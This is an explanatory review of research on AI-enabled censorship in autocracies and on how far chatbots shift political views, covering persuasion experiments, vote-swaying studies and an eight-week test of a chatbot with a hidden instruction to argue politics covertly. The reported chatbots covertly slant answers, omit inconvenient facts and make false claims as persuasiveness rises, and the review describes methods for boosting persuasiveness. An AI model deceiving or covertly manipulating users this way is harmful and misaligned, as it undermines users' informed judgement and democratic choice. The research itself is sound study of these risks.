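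*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a system that is powerful but still struggles with ambiguous posts. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing whether people might live to 150. When a user of the messaging app WeChat joked to a colleague about immortality, the message disappeared from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. But Chinese users keep inventing puns and code words, so companies still employ people to judge ambiguous posts. During the covid protests of 2022, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for a text filter to detect.

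*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues more broadly that any system that flags suspects needs a threshold. If the threshold is low, police harass many innocent people and make enemies, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Local officials add to the confusion by sending the capital whatever figures make them look good. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. This kept some people at home, but it also showed the public that the codes were not used only for health.

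Anastasopoulos and Lian call the state's exaggerated claims about its technology a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. People obey because they think the system detects everything, and they may stop once they see it fail. Iran installed cameras to catch women without headscarves, but many women kept defying the rule, and millions of people joined an uprising in January 2026. The regime survived by killing possibly more than 30,000 people.

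These cases are compatible with the findings of Beraja and colleagues. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the police already have on file, which is more useful against a small local protest than when a large part of the population is angry. Reducing local unrest by a quarter might still help a government if it stops some protests before they spread.

Better technology can reduce the share of false alarms, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say it cannot change the arithmetic. Suppose a million people include 100 genuine opponents. A system that is 99% accurate would flag about 10,000 innocent people, but one that is 99.99% accurate would flag about 100, so half of its alarms would be right. The harder problem is reaching that accuracy when people change their behaviour and officials keep redefining who counts as an opponent.

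Poor information also hurts the opposition. Gehlbach and colleagues note that in a very repressive state, neither the ruler nor the ruler's opponents know how popular the ruler is. Someone who hates the government but thinks she is alone is unlikely to march. A ruler might therefore accept knowing less if it keeps opponents from finding one another, but this risks a single protest that could reveal to everyone how many people oppose the government.

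### How much could language models recover?

Language models should be good at recognising coded speech. Yang's argument applies most directly to systems that learn from what people write under repression, whereas a language model can also learn from exiles' writing, foreign newspapers and history books. It could probably use context to link a joke about living to 150 to Xi, even if no censor had labelled such a joke before.

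Yang and Law differ somewhat on how much outside text helps. According to Yang's summary, data from freer countries improves censorship, while Law cites simulations in which it did not make up for the bias in domestic data. Neither result settles what the newest models can do. China seems interested in using them for censorship. TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset for training a language model to censor, and Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, told the site that such a model would make control of information much more efficient and fine-grained.

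Models can also replace some of the people who distort information on its way to senior officials. Molly Roberts, a political scientist interviewed in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, says that AI could reduce a government's reliance on human agents with their own interests. A ministry could have software read the original complaints instead of relying on a mayor's summary. But the mayor may still decide which complaints to record, and the company selling the software has a reason to exaggerate its accuracy.

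Jennifer Pan, interviewed alongside Roberts, thinks nobody knows whether AI models will make sorting information easier overall, since they also produce far more text to sort. Chinese rules also require companies to censor their own models. When Pan asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting a section of the Great Wall, it deleted the whole conversation once Mao Zedong came up. A model that avoids politics would be poor at political analysis, but the security services could presumably get a version without those restrictions, so the rules would hinder them less than ordinary users.

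It is harder for a government to learn what people think when they stay silent than when they speak in code. If people avoid politics in public but discuss it with an AI agent, access to the agent's logs could give a government information it has never had. But using that information could destroy the source, because after a few arrests people would be as careful with their assistants as they are on Weibo. Xu makes a similar point about preventive repression, and says governments can limit the damage by hiding the repression.

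A government also needs a way to check a model's guesses. Zaman and Garimella could test their predictions of Indian users' votes because they knew how those users had voted. An autocrat has no honest election results to check predictions against, and people who are afraid of the police will also lie in surveys. If a model confidently labelled someone a secret opponent, her denial would not show whether the label was right. Language models are therefore much more useful for interpreting what people say than for discovering views they keep to themselves.

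### Could autonomous AI make authoritarian states less secure?

A ruler who relies on AI agents also risks losing control of them. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that falls outside the categories of legal and illegal, because legal rules are designed for people who can form intentions and suffer punishment. Veitch argues that governments lose the ability to direct such systems as they build them into their basic work. Veitch thinks authoritarian states are as exposed to this as democracies, just as even the strictest government can't stop polluted air at its border.

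The legal part of this argument matters less to a dictator, who doesn't need to hold an AI system responsible in court as long as someone can switch it off. The practical part is more serious, because a ruler who replaced unreliable police with AI would have to trust systems that few people around him understand, and an intruder who took over those systems might also control the police.

PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* adds that autocracies also depend on trust, including people's belief that the state's threats are real. AI-generated misinformation could weaken that trust, and tools of control could create the discontent they are meant to suppress.

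There is little evidence on this yet, since no state has handed its police work over to autonomous agents. The risk would depend on how many human staff the state kept. A regime whose agents failed could go back to the old methods only if it had kept its experienced officers, for example by having the agents sort tips for them.

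## How far can one conversation with a chatbot move political views and actions?

In experiments, talking to a chatbot for about ten minutes often moves people's views on a political issue by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. That is more than most human persuaders achieve, but most of the change fades within months. Nearly all of this evidence comes from survey experiments, so it indicates how persuasive a chatbot can be once someone is paying attention to it.

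### Views on policies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives the number of people as more than 42,000, so the larger figure probably counts some of them more than once. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

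The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. People who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points, although someone who moves from 30 to 45 is still against the policy.

The researchers also compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change to the chatbot | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
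| Newer post-training of the same model (GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasiveness (downloadable models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The team trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small, free model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the method added only about 0.6 points. Even so, a group without much money could build a persuasive chatbot, and a company would increase its model's persuasiveness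 more by changing its post-training or instructions than by making it bigger.

Conversation itself seems to make chatbots more persuasive. In the British experiments, talking to a chatbot was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the British experiments were much larger.

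### Views on candidates

Hause Lin and colleagues tested how chatbots affect voters before real elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that when the chatbots discussed policy, the one for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The one for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

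Some participants also changed how they planned to vote. David Rand, a senior author of the study, put the share at roughly one in ten in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

The American effects may have been smaller because nearly everybody already had a firm opinion of Trump. A related experiment in Massachusetts fits that explanation. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that chatbots there moved opinions by 10 points or more on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most voters had probably thought about much less than about Trump.

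Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Much of the AI's influence was therefore persuasion rather than manipulation.

### Comparison with adverts and human persuaders

Early comparisons found no advantage for AI over ordinary campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude with videos by human advocates and found the chatbots and the videos about equally persuasive.

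Newer models did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. One question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local students. Chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. (These are shares of people, not points on a 100-point scale.)

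In a second experiment in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted about 19% of people, GPT-5 16%, Gemini 3 15% and Grok 4 12%. The margins of error on these averages were wide, but the order was the same on both issues tested. All four companies have since released newer models. Safeguards made almost no difference, as a model refused to argue its assigned side in only one conversation across both experiments.

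*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger competition. Participants in Britain discussed a policy by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
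| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The AI won over 48% of the participants who started out opposed, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans.

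The rules somewhat limited the humans, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They were also talking to strangers. A friend, or a canvasser speaking in person, might do better.

### Many claims, delivered quickly

The leading explanation for these results is that chatbots can produce many relevant factual claims quickly. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

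Other experiments also link chatbots' persuasiveness to the claims and facts they use. In the British study of 707 issues, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Waldron reports that Lin and colleagues' chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

It isn't clear why the number of claims would matter. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about its contents. Slowing the AI down also changed more than the number of claims, since participants enjoyed the slower version less and felt less understood.

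Chen, Kalla and Le found that telling a chatbot to use more facts does not always make it more persuasive. Instructions to use information made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but in a randomized comparison they cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not change minds more than others. The strongest predictor of a large change was that the chatbot had urged the participant to do something, such as call a state representative, possibly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded.

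### The cost in accuracy

Chatbots tend to become less accurate as they become more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had an AI system check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was instructed to use information. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people 15.9 points and get about 30% of its claims wrong.

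The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the team told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). He suspects that a chatbot pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones.

People don't notice the false claims. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Some users might check an answer afterwards, but a chatbot can make 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and checking them all would take a lot of work.

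In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told them all to stick to facts.

### Reducing and spreading conspiracy beliefs

Chatbots can also persuade people out of false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Waldron describes later work in which such conversations were effective even when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not seem to depend on special trust in AI.

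Chatbots can spread conspiracy theories about as well as they can debunk them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour. They then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version had similar effects, so its safeguards made little difference here.

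Telling the model to use only accurate arguments helped a lot, because it could then raise belief in the theory by only 4.6 points but still lower it by 11. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory instead. It could still mislead people with true but selective facts, like the assistant that tells a voter only what favours one candidate.

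The researchers also tested four newer models, which they allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. A company can therefore build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, although it could presumably also remove the resistance.

True beliefs had some advantages. Debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. It also made people much less willing to post in favour of the theory on social media, while promotion barely made them more willing. When a chatbot corrected its own false claims straight afterwards, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. They were still open to contrary evidence, so this was not indoctrination. But outside an experiment, a controller who had slanted a chatbot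 would have no reason to correct its claims.

### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions is of limited use to a campaign if they don't act on them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and facial recognition. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to hear from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

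The chatbots that changed opinions the most were not the ones that got the most signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instructions and found almost no correlation (0.05) between a combination's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing. In the second, they compared eight strategies and found a correlation of 0.18, which could easily be due to chance. With so few conditions, neither experiment can rule out a moderate correlation.

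The evidence about facts is more convincing. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A chatbot that could use any of the strategies, including appeals to emotion and plans for when and how to act, raised it by 23.7 points. Across conditions, how much participants said they had learned closely tracked the change in opinion, but not the change in signing.

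A likely reason is that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. Someone who already wants electoral reform doesn't need more facts about it, but she might sign if somebody asks her, reminds her that she cares and shows her the form. A party could therefore use AI to get more of its existing supporters to act without changing anyone's opinion, and studies that measure only opinions would miss this.

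Chatbots can also raise money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a professional fundraiser ask them to give some of it to Save the Children. The fundraisers' firm had collected more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, so facts about an action may be more useful than facts about an issue. But the experiment did not include an AI without those instructions, so it can't show that they made the difference. Giving away part of a £1 bonus and signing a petition are both small sacrifices, so neither result establishes that a chatbot could get people to march or strike.

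### How long the effects last

Follow-up surveys show that part of the change lasts for weeks, and a little for months. In Britain, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. About a third of the effect on Americans' views of Harris and Trump remained after a month. In the immigration experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, almost the same share as for the human video.

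In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues re-surveyed 2,782 people five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not clearly different from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

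This pattern suits a campaign that reaches voters just before polling day better than it suits a ruler who wants to implant a lasting ideology. The ruler would have to keep repeating the message, and these experiments do not show whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect.

### The cost of persuading one voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated what it would cost to use chatbots in a real campaign. They started from a lasting effect of about 5 percentage points for both chatbots and videos, or one extra supporter for every 20 people. ("Voter" is a loose term here, because the researchers measured support for an immigration policy and not votes.)

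Paying someone on a survey website to talk to a chatbot cost about $2.39, or $48 for 20 conversations. Recruiting people through adverts on Meta's platforms cost $3.68 per conversation, or $74 for 20. For ordinary video adverts, the researchers assumed a price of 5 cents per view and an effect 1% as large as in the experiment, because people watch less attentively at home. An advert would then win one supporter per 2,000 views, at a cost of $100. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the range for chatbots in the published version as $48 to $75.

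The comparison is less favourable to chatbots than it looks, because the researchers reduced the estimated effect of adverts by 99% but did not reduce the estimate for chatbots. That left 1% of the adverts' effect, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. Using the median guess of 14% would lower the cost of adverts to about $7 per supporter, far below the chatbot's $48. Newer models are more persuasive, which would lower the chatbot's cost, but probably not enough to close that gap.

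Chatbots were also hard to use on a large scale. Of 8,253 people who saw a Meta advert offering $1 for a conversation, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to half of all American adults would win about 57,000 supporters. The survey website had around 110,000 active American users, enough to win about 5,500 supporters.

A company that already runs a popular assistant would not have to buy attention this way. But people mostly use it to ask about other things, and an assistant that kept bringing up immigration would soon annoy them.

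### What a paid conversation leaves out

Simon argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them once you have it. The experiments did not test whether a chatbot can get attention, because participants had agreed to take part, knew which issue they were discussing and usually had to stay for at least two exchanges to be paid. Many stayed longer than they had to, so they may have enjoyed it, but people who sign up for online surveys are probably more willing than most to discuss politics with a stranger or a machine. An assistant that slips politics into its answers to everyday requests would have none of these advantages, and Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment suggests that its effect would be far smaller.

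Most of the results are unlikely to come from participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, because people gave real money and their own names, and part of the change in opinion remained months later.

Participants in these experiments heard only one side, which is the most important difference from an election. A voter who talks to one candidate's chatbot may then see the other candidate's adverts, argue with her brother or ask a second chatbot whether the first was right. If both parties had equally persuasive chatbots, much of their effect might cancel out. Researchers could test this by giving people two opposing chatbots, or by letting them look things up during the conversation. The one-sided experiments might be a better guide to a country where the government controls every assistant and most of the news.

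## Does a chatbot used every day shift views without being noticed?

In an eight-week field experiment, a chatbot that slipped political arguments into everyday conversations barely changed its users' views. Researchers have found larger effects when they built slant into something people were using for a task, such as a search summary or essay help, but they usually measured those effects within minutes.

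### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues tried to copy ordinary use. They emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave those who signed up a chatbot with web search, voice and a daily news digest. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks people used it for small paid tasks, such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

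The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,422 had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue about universal basic income. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary version. The remaining 632 also kept the ordinary version, but had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

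The chatbot's hidden instruction was to argue against the user's existing view on basic income, so it argued for the policy with opponents and against it with supporters. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was discussing a related topic such as jobs or taxes. When a mention in the last paragraph of a reply looked forced, another AI model deleted that paragraph. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about work and money.

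By the end, the covert chatbot had moved people 0.034 standard deviations (SD) towards the side it argued, compared with 0.36 SD for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no vote, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. It passed the researchers' preregistered test, which looked only for movement in the expected direction, but its margin of error ran from just below zero to 0.069 SD. Seven surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

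### Why so little changed

The chatbot seldom had occasion to mention basic income, and did so in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to come across the message, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and by the end the share had reached 60%. They estimate that reaching that many people without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

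But rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. This is less than 60% mainly because some mentions of basic income did not argue the assigned side. If those people had moved as far as people did after the open conversation (0.36 SD), the average shift across the whole group would have been about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36), five times what the researchers found. Instead, the people who encountered the argument moved about 0.07 SD, a fifth as far as people did after the open conversation.

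The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income in each conversation where the subject came up, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A remark in the middle of an answer about savings accounts can't make many points, and the leading explanation for chatbots' persuasiveness is that they make a lot of them. The models were capable of persuading people about basic income. In a separate experiment, one open conversation on the subject moved people's views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

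Users with more exposure were not persuaded more. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the effect on opinions was about the same in both groups. Both groups had few such conversations, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen after fifty.

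Some of the effect may have faded before the final survey. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who had raised a relevant topic with the chatbot in the previous 24 hours, about three times the average for the whole group, and 0.059 SD among those who had done so in the previous week. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from other users. Still, the pattern fits the fading seen after open conversations.

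### What users noticed

Even this restrained chatbot made some users suspicious. Its users rated it 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale than users of the ordinary version rated theirs, and 0.13 points more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it (by 0.13 points) or keep using it (by 0.14 points).

Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion would hurt a company's business, and that pushing harder would hurt it more. They also generated openly persuasive replies to 437 messages that users had sent the covert chatbot. A separate model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the covert replies higher on average, so a company that wanted larger effects would have to give people answers they liked less.

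That loss might be small in practice. The covert group trusted the chatbot as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages, although the weekly payments could have hidden a drop in use. The participants were also free to go back to what they had used before. Someone whose assistant has access to her accounts and remembers two years of her plans might tolerate a slight suspicion of bias for much longer.

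### When the user raises the subject

A smaller test on the same platform is less reassuring. For nine days in July, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned 4,423 users to one of two chatbots. If social media came up, one chatbot argued that it was good for people's mental health, and the other gave both sides. The researchers then paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, without telling them about the slant.

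The slanted version moved opinions 0.168 SD in its direction, about five times the effect of eight weeks of remarks about basic income. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101 SD. It then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several weeks and fell to 0.03 SD by the ninth week, small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The chatbot had instructions to leave out the harms of social media unless the user raised them, and to steer web searches towards favourable sources. Most of the effect came from users becoming less likely to agree with two statements: that too much social media harms young people's mental health, and that scientists agree it is harmful. A one-sided summary of the evidence had therefore changed what people thought experts believed, which could matter more than changing their opinion on a single policy.

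This test was not registered in advance, and paying people to raise a subject removes the main obstacle the covert chatbot faced. But it shows that a hidden slant can work once the user raises the subject. The basic income result is therefore reassuring mainly about chatbots that have to bring up politics themselves. A company could wait for users to ask about politics and slant only those answers.

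A chatbot's chances to shift political views depend on how often people discuss politics with it. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year on these broader subjects. These conversations are probably concentrated among people who follow politics closely, and these people tend to be the hardest to persuade. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers on many subjects would also give outside researchers more chances to catch it.

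### Would one percentage point matter?

A shift of one point could decide a very close election. In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. If a fifth of those voters had used the same slanted assistant, and half of those users had opposed the candidate it favoured, it could have shifted the votes of some of those 500,000 opponents. The estimate applies only to them, because the experiment tested only arguments against people's existing views. If 1% of them had switched sides, 5,000 votes would have moved. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would have changed by 10,000, nearly enough to reverse the result.

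But the margin of error on that one point runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the assistant in the Georgia example could have reduced its candidate's margin by 16,000 votes or increased it by 37,000, which is too uncertain for anyone planning to steal an election to rely on.

The estimate could also be too high or too low for a real product. Some parts of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Views on basic income are easier to change than views on a presidential candidate, and the researchers paid people to keep talking and added features that encouraged them to discuss the economy. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue.

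Other features of the study probably made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately mild, and the researchers changed only the system prompt, whereas a company could also use post-training to make its model more persuasive. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks when the arguments began, while Amodei's prediction concerns agents that have learned about their users over years. The researchers had also told participants they might see persuasive information. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the effect was so small, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

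### Slant built into a task

In other experiments, people used a tool with a built-in slant. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, based on the early model GPT-3, whose suggestions for continuing their sentences favoured one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those with no assistant.

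People wrote 63% of their sentences without any help from the assistant, so they had not just accepted its suggestions to finish quickly. Few noticed the slant. Only 10% of people who shared the assistant's view thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), found a similar effect with newer models. Its 2,582 participants wrote about standardised testing, some of them with AI suggestions that favoured it. On a five-point scale, the views of people who saw the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the position the AI suggested than the views of people who wrote alone. Views shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. The suggestions also had more effect than a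 plain list of the same arguments, so new information can't fully explain the shift.

One possible reason is that the assistant changes how people write. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who write with AI search their own memory for ideas less and spend more effort judging and developing the ideas on the screen. Someone who would have started with her own objection to a policy may never think of it because she is judging the suggested sentence instead. Williams-Ceci also suggests that people may infer their opinions from what they have just written. Her experiments were not designed to test which explanation is right.

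Slanted advice can affect decisions too. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to act as a mayor and divide money among four public services, then discuss their plan with a chatbot. The researchers had made some of the chatbots liberal or conservative without telling the participants. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot then cut the share for education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut the share for public safety by 6.6 points and raised the share for education by 5.0. Nearly half the participants had asked the chatbot for its opinion.

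A slanted AI summary can shift people's attitudes even when the same page presents the other side. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans imitation search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. The summary used only information from the results, but it moved attitudes in its direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

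Effects on policy support were less consistent. Summaries of harms changed support for restrictions by 0.23 SD, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect. Participants couldn't click on the results or choose what to search for, and someone with their own question might read further down the page.

The results are easiest to compare in standard deviations:

| Form of slant | Effect on opinions | When researchers measured it |
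|---|---|---|
| Passing remarks over eight weeks (Velez and colleagues) | 0.034 SD | At the end of the eight weeks |
| Answers on a subject that people were paid to raise (Velez and colleagues) | 0.168 SD, then 0.101 SD | During the test, then three weeks later |
| Suggested sentences (Jakesch and colleagues) | 0.19 to 0.22 SD | Soon after writing |
| Search summaries (Xu and colleagues) | 0.25 to 0.27 SD | Straight after reading |
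| One openly persuasive conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 SD | Straight after the conversation |

The studies used different topics and questions, so small differences between the rows mean little. Timing probably accounts for part of the gap between the first row and the others. But people in the other experiments were also concentrating on the topic, while the users who heard about basic income had usually asked about something else.

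All these experiments show what a slant could do if someone built one in. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) tested existing products on articles from 15 news outlets and found that their summaries were less politically biased than the originals. Someone who switches from reading a partisan website to reading AI summaries of it may therefore get a more balanced account.

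### Does it help to warn people?

Warnings seem to work better against an argument than against a suggestion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that showing people a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their minds gave them some protection. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive to Americans who were told beforehand that it leaned towards the party they opposed.

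Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that warning people about a writing assistant's bias would reduce its effect, but it did not, whether the warning came before or after people wrote. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who noticed the chatbot's bias were not clearly less affected by it, although those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. Perhaps warnings work by preparing people to argue back, but people don't think to argue with a suggestion for their own essay. If so, a general notice that an assistant may be biased would help least when the bias is hardest to see.

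### Is attention the bottleneck?

Simon expects AI's influence to stay limited for the foreseeable future, because attention is hard to get and views that people already hold are even harder to change. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute is also unsure whether people would choose to have the long, fact-filled conversations that change minds in experiments. Velez and colleagues' chatbot found an opening in 3.4% of conversations, which is good evidence for Simon's point.

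Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to highly persuasive AI, yet there is no evidence of it working outside studies. This is a good reason to doubt that AI is already changing votes on a huge scale, but a weaker reason to rule out small effects. Velez and colleagues needed a randomised experiment with thousands of people to measure an effect of 0.034 SD, and an outsider could not detect it by looking at election results.

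AI agents might reach more users with a message than chatbots do, because they don't have to wait for a question. An agent that is always on can send its user a morning briefing, recommend an article or remind her that the voter registration deadline is approaching. Velez and colleagues added a simple version of this, a news story and suggested topics, which nearly doubled the share of users who encountered the message within three weeks.

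More chances to persuade may not be enough to shift views, since users in that experiment who had persuasive conversations more often were no more persuaded. The stronger reason for concern is that agents take over tasks where they can slant the work itself. A woman who asks her agent to summarise the news, or to draft a letter to her representative about a new housing development, is already paying attention to the result, so the agent doesn't need to change the subject. She may take its choice of facts for her own judgement.

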